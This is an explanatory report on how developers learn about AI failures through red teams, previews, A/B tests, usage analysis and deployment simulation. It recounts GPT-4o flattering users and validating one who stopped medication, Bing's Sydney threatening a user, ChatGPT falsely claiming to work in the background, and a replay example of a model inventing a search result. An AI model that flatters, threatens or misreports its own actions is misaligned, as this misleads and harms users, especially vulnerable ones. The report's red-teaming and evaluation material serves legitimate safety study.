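A developer could compare malicious users with red teamers directly by collecting requests from banned accounts and from a red team that attacked the same model during the same months, then measuring what share of each set the same safeguards flag. If the safeguards flagged 60% of the red team's requests but 10% of the malicious users', the red team's results would greatly overstate the protection. The sample should also include accounts that the developer caught by other means, such as an outside tip, because the safeguards will look better than they are if it contains only malicious users they flagged.

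### The attackers nobody catches

Broad release does not reliably expose the most capable attackers either. Anthropic assumes that users who openly state malicious intent are probably not very sophisticated, since skilled users can hide the purpose of their work. Sometimes users don't know the purpose themselves. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

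Developers can report only the attackers they catch, and they usually report only the most interesting of those. Anthropic, for example, says its September cases are not typical misuse. Readers therefore can't tell from these reports what share of attackers a company misses. Trends in detected cases are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least medium risk grew from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

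The absence of cases is equally ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos during the nine months its September report covers, and it points to the strong safeguards on these models. But the public had Fable for little more than two of those months, and the report would look the same if hackers had gone unnoticed.

A user who is refused can also continue an operation where the developer can't see it. OpenAI's models refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its models only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports.

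These objections weaken the case for broad release, but they don't strengthen the case for private testing, which would not have attracted this user at all. Broad release at least gives the developer repeated chances to notice a mistake, and even the state-backed operators of GTG-1002 were conspicuous because they worked so fast and for so long. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also finds misuse through intelligence partners and public sources. These can reveal an attacker whose conversations look harmless, but only if the attacker has begun to act outside those conversations.

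### Making recruited attackers more realistic

Developers could give recruited attackers the goals that criminals have. For example, they might ask recruits to take money from a mock company, or to persuade consenting volunteers in a fraud experiment to send token payments, rather than to produce a piece of malware. The recruits should be free to change schemes, as real attackers do. A campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Recruits should also be allowed to use other companies' models, since OpenAI increasingly sees attackers combine several.

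Such a test needs weeks, several accounts and a penalty for getting caught. The developer could mix the attackers' accounts with those of ordinary customers, tell none of its analysts, and record how long each attacker's account lasts before it is banned. This would measure the time to detection, which threat reports usually lack. If the model is not yet public, the developer could hide the accounts among those of staff and early customers, although they would be easier to find in a smaller group.

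Who is recruited also matters. Fraud investigators, former intelligence officers and reformed offenders know how malicious operations make money, divide labour and deal with setbacks, which jailbreak specialists may never have had to learn. Some would need careful vetting before they got access to an unreleased model, and most could do this work with the safeguards on.

All this would cost much more than a week-long contest, and hired attackers still wouldn't have a weapons laboratory or a scam centre's workforce. But a team that spent two months running a mock influence campaign for a demanding client would probably ask the model to write its progress reports, as the Russian operators did.

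## Whether early users and A/B tests predict what happens at mass rollout

People who sign up for a preview usually mean no harm, but they are a poor sample of the public. They tend to be more curious about AI than most people, and because they know the product is unfinished, they may dismiss an answer that would mislead someone who trusted it. Many test the model with riddles or small programming tasks instead of asking about a rash or a debt. Plenty lose interest after a few days, before a harm that builds slowly could develop. A little-known preview also attracts few people who want to embarrass the company, because a ridiculous answer from an experiment is barely worth posting.

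Mass rollout reaches people who never asked for the product, such as someone who searches the web and finds an AI-written answer above the links. It can also take away an older version that people are attached to. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* concluded that even people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model. Volunteers who can switch back to the old version at any time are unlikely to reveal how users will react to losing it.

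Developers narrow the sample further with their own entry rules. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), dots went first to adults on some of its more expensive plans, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Keeping teenagers out of an early trial of such an agent is sensible, but the developer then learns nothing from the trial about how teenagers would use it.

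### A group that is nearly absent

Pollsters routinely correct an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. If people over 65 make up 5% of respondents but 20% of voters, the pollster gives each of their answers a weight of four. A developer could reweight preview conversations the same way, provided the preview includes enough people from each group.

Suppose a failure occurs in one in 500 conversations with people over 80, perhaps because the model misunderstands how they describe their medicines. This group accounts for 0.01% of conversations in the preview and 1% after release. The table also includes an A/B test as large as the preview, with randomly chosen users.

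| | Opt-in preview | A/B test | Mass rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| Share from people over 80 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations with people over 80 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Expected failures | 0.2 | 20 | 2,000 |

There is an 82% chance that the preview contains no case at all. To correct for the shortage of people over 80, the developer would count each of their conversations a hundred times, but with no cases the forecast would still be zero. If one case does turn up, the reweighted forecast is 10,000 failures after release, five times the true number. The method would be right on average over many previews, but the developer runs only one, and no single preview can give a forecast close to 2,000.

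By the rule of three, the developer needs about 1,500 conversations with people over 80 for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. At that group's current share of preview conversations, the preview would have to reach 15 million conversations to include that many. Recruiting 150 people over 80 and asking each of them to have ten varied conversations would be much cheaper than enlarging the preview.

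But the developer must first suspect that age matters. A random sample includes people over 80 without anyone having to think of them, which is the main advantage of an A/B test over a preview. A/B tests raise an ethical problem, though, because participants usually don't know they are trying a new version and can't decline. Someone also still has to notice 20 bad conversations among a million.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

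OpenAI ran an A/B test before it released the update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers created many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried these on some of OpenAI's users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

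OpenAI measured the wrong thing in its A/B tests, but its sample was probably representative. It describes the participants as "a small number of our users" and does not say how it chose them. However, such tests normally assign users at random, and nothing suggests that these users were unusual.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. These mostly show whether people like a model, and people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use the thumbs ratings as a reward in training. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI was therefore judging HH partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped make it flatter people. Testing HH on ten times as many users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

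Averages also hide harm to a few people. Suppose 55% of users prefer a new version, and it then harms one user in 1,000 so badly that every harmed user turns against it. The share who prefer it falls to about 54.9%, which nobody would notice. If the model flatters someone into a bad decision, that person may still give it a thumbs-up, and then the share doesn't fall at all.

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff warned about HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. OpenAI says its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its launch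 process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Such a test would have been a better way to settle the disagreement than asking more users what they liked.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By late Sunday OpenAI was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began moving users back to an earlier version. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a reported exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

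Many of the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who were hardly representative either. The ordinary users in the A/B test had liked the model, and it took an unusual minority to show what was wrong with it. This is a point in favour of broad release, which lets such users come forward without the developer having to find them.

But the public was much slower to expose a milder form of the same fault. When OpenAI rolled back HH, it returned to GG, a version from late March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. ChatGPT's users had had GG for about a month without prompting a rollback, and OpenAI kept it as the default after HH to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. People easily notice a sudden change in a familiar product but may get used to a gradual one.

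OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, also said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using people's feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes, so outsiders could not check them. GPT-5, released that August, did validate users less.

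### Google's AI Overviews, 2023 to 2024

The other two cases involve models several generations old, but they remain useful because the companies tested the products on outsiders first and later explained what had gone wrong.

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above Google's ordinary search results. Google introduced them in 2023 as an opt-in experiment called the Search Generative Experience, and opened them to everyone in the United States about a year later. Google's head of search told people they could ask "whatever's on your mind" (Reid, 2024, *Generative AI in Search*). Within days, users were sharing screenshots of summaries that suggested putting glue on pizza to make the cheese stick, or that treated how many rocks a person should eat as a serious question.

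Self-selection explains only part of this failure. Google's *AI Overviews* says the company had also used red teams, tested samples of typical queries and tried the feature on a proportion of its search traffic. A test on search traffic can reach people who never signed up for the experiment. But the launch gave people a reason to ask Google how many rocks to eat. Practically nobody had asked that before the screenshots spread, so even a perfectly random sample of past searches would almost certainly have missed it.

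Google's search system then had very little to draw on, because hardly any web pages discuss eating rocks seriously. One of the few that mentioned it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the summary linked to that page. The pizza advice came from a discussion forum, where Google says sarcastic remarks can be mistaken for real advice.

A small group of testers told to make Google look foolish could probably have found this weakness in an afternoon of asking absurd questions, without millions of searches. Google does not say whether its red teams had such instructions. The company may have considered ridiculous answers less urgent than dangerous ones, which is reasonable, but a system that mistakes satire for fact could also do so when the question is serious.

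Some of the faults were in answers to serious questions. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that it asked which wild mushrooms were safe to eat and got a long, mostly correct summary that left out a lot of information. A mushroom expert given early access could have spotted those gaps more reliably than an ordinary user, who might have trusted the answer.

Google reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview produced a violation of its content policies. At exactly that rate, it would have needed to test about 21 million different queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. The figure covers only content that Google considers harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules, not every wrong answer. It also counts a query once no matter how many people type it, so it doesn't show how many users saw a bad summary.

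The public's reports were also unreliable. Google said people had faked many of the screenshots, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. A developer that relies on the public to find failures has to spend time working out which reports are real.

The opt-in year was also a limited test because Google kept changing the product. 9to5Google (2024) noticed that AI summaries seemed to appear less often after the public launch than during the experiment. Showing fewer summaries was probably safer, but it meant the volunteers had tried a somewhat different service.

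After the errors, Google made more than a dozen technical changes. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead people. It also restricted the summaries for queries where they weren't helpful and added protections for health questions. These changes cover whole classes of queries, so the repairs prompted by a few widely shared jokes may also have helped people who asked other questions.

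### Bing Chat, 2020 to 2023

Microsoft tested its search chatbot on outsiders twice and learned far more the second time. The first trial began in India in late 2020, with a chatbot codenamed Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her nobody would believe her if she reported it. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine but found them similar to those other users saw three months later.

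Semafor reported that another user on the forum asked Microsoft to fix or remove the bot, and that the customer service representative didn't seem to know which product the user meant. After the chatbot launched in the US, the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin claimed that nobody in the earlier markets had complained about such behaviour, but he later conceded that a few complaints seemed to have escaped his team.

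Microsoft said the Indian trial had used earlier models, which might have limited what the trial could reveal about the new Bing. That explanation became less convincing in 2026. After a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which it had initially denied. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft reportedly went ahead without clearance from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. It is not clear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4.

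The second trial began in February 2023, when Microsoft started to admit people to the new Bing from a waiting list. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, was already calling it possibly one of the most hilariously inappropriate uses of AI so far. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Fortune (2023) listed more ordinary faults, such as wrong financial calculations and confusion about the year.

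Microsoft's review of the first seven days, *The new Bing & Edge*, traced the odd behaviour mainly to sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that the model lost track of which question it was answering in long sessions, and that it sometimes copied the tone of the person provoking it. The company had not fully expected people to use a search tool for entertainment, but some had chatted for two hours. As with GPT-4o, average ratings were good despite a serious fault, with 71% of that week's ratings for Bing's AI-powered answers being positive.

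In another post under the same title, Microsoft announced a limit of five exchanges per session and 50 a day. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, so the session limit made little difference to most users. This crude fix stopped conversations before they reached the length at which the model went wrong, but did not necessarily make the model better at long ones. Microsoft relaxed the limits gradually, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports a later increase from six exchanges to ten.

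In this case, a preview did catch a serious failure. Bing had about 100 million daily users soon afterwards, and Microsoft limited the chatbot before most of them could use it. When it opened the service to more people in May 2023, Microsoft (2023) called learning from the preview "critical" to that expansion.

Self-selection helped here, because someone who joins a waiting list out of curiosity is more likely to spend two hours provoking a chatbot than someone who wants the football results. The preview also got far more publicity than the Indian trial, and its users included journalists with a reason to push the model into saying strange things. So the number of people looking for embarrassing answers seems to depend on a product's fame as well as on how many people can use it.

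Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* quotes another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, making a similar case for testing with customers. If Gupta's account is genuine, the executives were right that outsiders were useful but wrong to treat the February preview as necessary, because a customer in a limited market had already described the failure on Microsoft's own forum, where the company could have read it and acted.

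Even careful early testers can find a real problem but suggest the wrong cause. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Their behaviour sometimes hinted at attachment. They thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it they would miss it when the test ended. The feature led OpenAI to commission its first study of how ChatGPT affects people's emotions, which included a month-long trial with 981 recruits. The trial found that the voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes.

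### What became of OpenAI's alpha phase

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches so that interested users could give direct feedback. A year and a half later, it doesn't appear to have published findings from such a phase or named a failure that one caught.

In September 2025 TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unannounced features, spotted a list of "Alpha models" in ChatGPT. The list vanished quickly and seemed to have appeared by mistake, so it may have been meant only for staff. OpenAI's notes for late September and October 2026 mention several feature betas and previews, but no alpha test of a new model that ordinary users could join. One of those betas, which suggests a user's next message in the company's coding tool, is on by default for the Pro subscribers who have it, so it isn't opt-in in the usual sense.

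For its main models, OpenAI has relied more on people it chooses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses before the model's release in April. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also went to chosen customers first, and Astra's wider rollout excluded users on the free and cheapest paid plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

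Partners can tell OpenAI a lot about whether a model does their work properly, but they are much less likely to discover how it responds to a lonely teenager or someone asking for marriage advice. OpenAI said it had underestimated this kind of personal use in 2025.

Staggering a launch by subscription does not necessarily solve this. OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to ChatGPT's main chat window on 7 October 2026, starting with the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. It added free users and subscribers to Go, another paid plan, from the next day. But the early users mostly got GPT-6 Sol, while free and Go users got a different model, GPT-6 Luna. The extra day could reveal problems with the new interface, but it was not a trial of Luna.

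An alpha phase would be more informative if OpenAI invited users at random, across all its plans, instead of waiting for volunteers. Those who accepted would still differ from those who declined, but OpenAI would know how many had declined in each group and could send more invitations where too few had accepted. It could also run the trial for several weeks and ask participants both whether they liked the model and what it had persuaded them to do.

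## What the usage data of millions of people can show

Broad release gives a developer more conversations than any team could read. The developer learns from them only if someone examines them, so it needs ways to pick out the few that deserve a closer look.

### Ratings, complaints and filters

Ratings are the easiest signal to collect, but users rated the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 favourably, and ratings of Claude show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over personal decisions and moral judgements. Users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. A developer who searched only conversations rated thumbs-down would miss many of these.

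Messages from users contain more detail, but people don't always realise that they are describing a fault. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Because the senders were not complaining, a support desk might have classified the emails as praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call the emails one of the first signs that something was wrong.

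Developers also run classifiers over conversations, but these find only what someone has chosen to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Classifiers can also make errors on the dangers they cover. OpenAI later admitted that ChatGPT had shown some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had scored the content as less serious than it was.

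### Clio and Anthropic Insights

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns nobody had listed beforehand, without staff reading the conversations. It works as follows:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
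2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups neighbouring answers into clusters.
3. The tool discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary. Another check removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.
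5. The tool arranges the clusters in a hierarchy and on a map, which analysts can colour by, for example, how often Claude refused.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, 100 million would cost about $49,000, which a large developer could afford every day.

For safety work, Anthropic omits the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace a cluster back to accounts. This work exposed a network of automated accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

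Anthropic also used Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it thought red teams could not anticipate every risk. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped staff refine the safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name a failure the red teams had missed.

Clio can also be used to check the classifiers. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But Anthropic treated the model's ratings as correct, so it could not use this comparison to find harms that both missed.

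Clio is poor at finding rare events. If an analyst examines 250,000 conversations and the smallest permitted cluster has 50, a pattern must occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to appear. The one-in-a-million failures that testers are most likely to miss would not appear. Removing the minimum helps only partly, because k-means can group unusual conversations badly. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for spotting a single case of extreme misuse.

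Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Researchers now write their own questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask for a problem in every conversation, Claude will supply one, however small. The resulting clusters would then make failures look more common and more serious than they are. Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that nothing was notable.

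### When a user's mood gets worse

OpenAI has tried to find unknown failures from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) is based on the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't know what went wrong. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users who become more frustrated, anxious or discouraged. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT caused the change and, if so, explain what it did and quote the evidence. Finally, they group similar failures.

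Some failures would have been hard to recognise from ChatGPT's answer alone. One user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that automates spreadsheet work, to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking for confirmation or making a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and reported the loss. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

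Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but examining only those would miss many violations. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, for example, they would make up only about 10% of the conversations with violations.

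The missing cases are probably not random. When a chatbot confirms someone's delusions, that person may be delighted, like the people who wrote to Altman, so a search for unhappy users would probably miss some of the most dangerous conversations. Sheahan reports that judges found some failures that users seemed not to notice, but only in conversations that had already gone badly for some reason. In what Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, a judge noticed a possible romance scam because the messages the user wanted rewritten were full of distress.

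Detection improved with stronger judges. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than OpenAI's older o3 model, which scored higher than the still older o1. F1 combines the share of real problems a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5's severity ratings were also closest to the experts'. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the alarms in real use.

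A developer that still has last year's records, and permission to use them, can search them again with a better judge and may find failures that everyone missed at the time.

### People in distress

Harm to people in distress is probably the best example of a failure that developers came to understand through large numbers of users over a long time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, for the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time and for the 1.2 billion it has now. The second conversion assumes that the shares have stayed the same.

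| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1.2 billion | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

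OpenAI worked with clinicians to write detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, then applied them to a sample of real traffic. It says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve and its users change, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases.

Even rare false alarms could make the estimate far too high. Suppose 70 users in a sample of 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 56 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will flag about 156 people in total, and the estimate will be more than double the true share. At one in 10,000, it will flag about 66, and the estimate will be almost right. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

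The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users would have been ill or suicidal without it, and it may have helped some of them. The failure is a bad response to such a person, and OpenAI measured those responses separately. It estimated that updates to GPT-5 had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. Clinicians who judged responses of this kind agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts would disagree about how many responses were failures.

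Sharma and colleagues did something similar for Claude, using Clio on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, mostly because Claude had agreed emphatically with what the user already believed. Some users thought they were being persecuted or had a divine mission. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, for instance by acting on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people may never return to the chat to say what happened. Most users who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret.

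At a rate of 0.076%, the rule of three implies that about 4,000 test conversations would give a 95% chance of seeing a severe case, if they resembled the public's. Fifty thousand such conversations would contain about 38. But testers' conversations were different, because testers were seldom in a crisis, seldom talked to a chatbot for weeks, and were mostly looking for other things.

### Long conversations, lawsuits and reporters

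OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test with one question and one graded reply can't detect this kind of failure.

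OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent cases made it important to do so sooner. That month, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT had at times suggested a crisis line to him but had also discouraged him from telling his family. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

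Lawsuits and reporters revealed what happened to people afterwards, which usage data usually doesn't show. A family can compare the chat history with a death or a hospital stay, while the developer may see only that the account is no longer used. But these cases are a very unrepresentative sample, and a complaint presents only one side. By February 2026 a court had brought a number of the lawsuits together in one California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which asked people to reserve judgement until the facts emerged.

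Outside pressure does not explain everything OpenAI did. In June, before the Raine lawsuit, its head of safety systems was already describing the company's work to protect vulnerable users. But the public seems to have learned about the problem with long conversations sooner because of the case. A week after OpenAI admitted that problem, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models.

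The problem has been slow to fix. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

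### Whether recruited users could have found it earlier

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had found part of the problem five years earlier. In 2020, she asked the company's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She was worried about people growing attached to Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology. She later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". One person's questions were enough to discover that a chatbot could fail someone in distress, without hundreds of millions of users.

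Working out how often a new version makes people worse would have been harder. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran the month-long trial with 981 recruits. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a group of 981 people who resembled the public would have only about a 50% chance of including anyone who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Showing that a new version had doubled the rate would take about 34,000 people on each version, by the usual statistical standards.

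A developer could run a smaller trial by recruiting the people most at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and that studies put them at 5% to 15% of the population. If they made up 10% and accounted for all the cases, a trial restricted to them would need about 3,300 people on each version. Giving such people a model that may harm them raises an obvious ethical objection, but clinicians could monitor the trial and stop it, whereas the same people can use a public release without any monitoring.

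The trial with 981 recruits also could not have measured the effect of the most sycophantic updates, because they came after it, in spring 2025. It did find a link between heavy use and poor outcomes. That link was a reason to keep investigating, even though it may exist because lonely people use chatbots more.

Once somebody has described a failure, simulated conversations are a faster substitute for usage data. OpenAI tested its October 2025 update to GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The previous version met OpenAI's standards in 27% of them and the updated version in 92%. OpenAI had chosen the conversations because models handled them badly, so ordinary users would have seen failures far less often. A contracted team could run a test of this size before a release. Usage data helped OpenAI decide what the test should contain, but the questions Krueger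 asked in 2020 could have been a starting point.

### What the records leave out

The tools that protect privacy are worst at detecting harms that develop slowly. Sharma and colleagues could only analyse single conversations, and each Anthropic Insights study draws a fresh random sample rather than following the same people. If someone spends three months withdrawing from friends and turning to Claude instead, each conversation may look harmless.

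Since May 2026, OpenAI has connected separate ChatGPT conversations through "safety summaries". These are short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and consults only when there is a serious concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and threats to others, so they would not reveal a growing dependence that never reaches a crisis.

Business traffic is another large gap. Anthropic excluded all Team, Enterprise and API customers from its published Clio results and its 2026 studies. It examines some API traffic in safety investigations, but not from certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. If a hospital under such a contract used Claude to check doses, a dangerous error could recur for months without appearing in any data Anthropic is allowed to read, and the hospital would have to notice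 and report it.

Users can also exclude their own conversations. Sheahan's judges searched only the conversations of people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone with an embarrassing or dangerous problem may be more likely than most to turn that setting off.

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer usually receives none of their conversations. The developer can read what users post online or ask them to report problems, but cannot search the conversations for early signs of problems that users missed. Releasing such a model broadly therefore exposes the public to its failures while giving the developer very little of the information that is supposed to justify the exposure.

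### Who gets to see the evidence

Most of the evidence from a broad release stays with the developer. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of broad release, that it lets society as a whole learn how AI fails. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that data on real use is "concentrated in a handful of labs". Outsiders can study public collections of conversations such as WildChat, but these contain more casual use than Claude's traffic does.

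In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The groups did not see the conversations themselves, only cluster summaries and counts, which Anthropic reviewed first and later released to the public. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could compare the summaries with the original conversations. Anthropic removed one entire set of Oxford's results after concluding that a badly worded question had probably made them misleading.

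The pilot produced useful research, but most of it was not about failures. The Stanford group's *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined how people divide work with Claude and found that more than half of conversations involved tasks with real consequences. Oxford studied how people feel while using the model, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic also withheld or edited descriptions of how users had got round its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study. Publishing the descriptions could have helped attackers, but they were also the best evidence in the data about whether the safeguards work.

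Wider access can also put users' privacy at risk. A team at Imperial College London ran a privacy audit and could not identify anyone from the summaries. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that a local copy of Clio could leak private information, and they argue that the audit does not rule out such leaks.

Developers could tell the public much more without releasing any conversations. OpenAI warns that its future estimates of users in distress may not be comparable with past ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. Each month, it could apply both the October 2025 definitions and the improved ones to a new sample, and publish both results with their error rates. Outsiders could then see whether the share of users in distress was rising, though they would still have to trust OpenAI's count.

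## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A developer can also test a model before release by taking saved conversations between real users and an older model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the failures. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and has compared some of the resulting forecasts with what happened after release. That comparison is probably the most direct evidence of how much a developer can learn in advance.

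Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model answer that message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
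3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have AI graders count how often each listed kind occurs. If it occurs in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 in 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders over real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for help with a tax form and, after three exchanges, told it to look up a deadline. The replay keeps the three exchanges and the last request, but GPT-5.4 writes the reply, which the user never sees. If GPT-5.4 invents a search result, a grader records a case of lying about tools.

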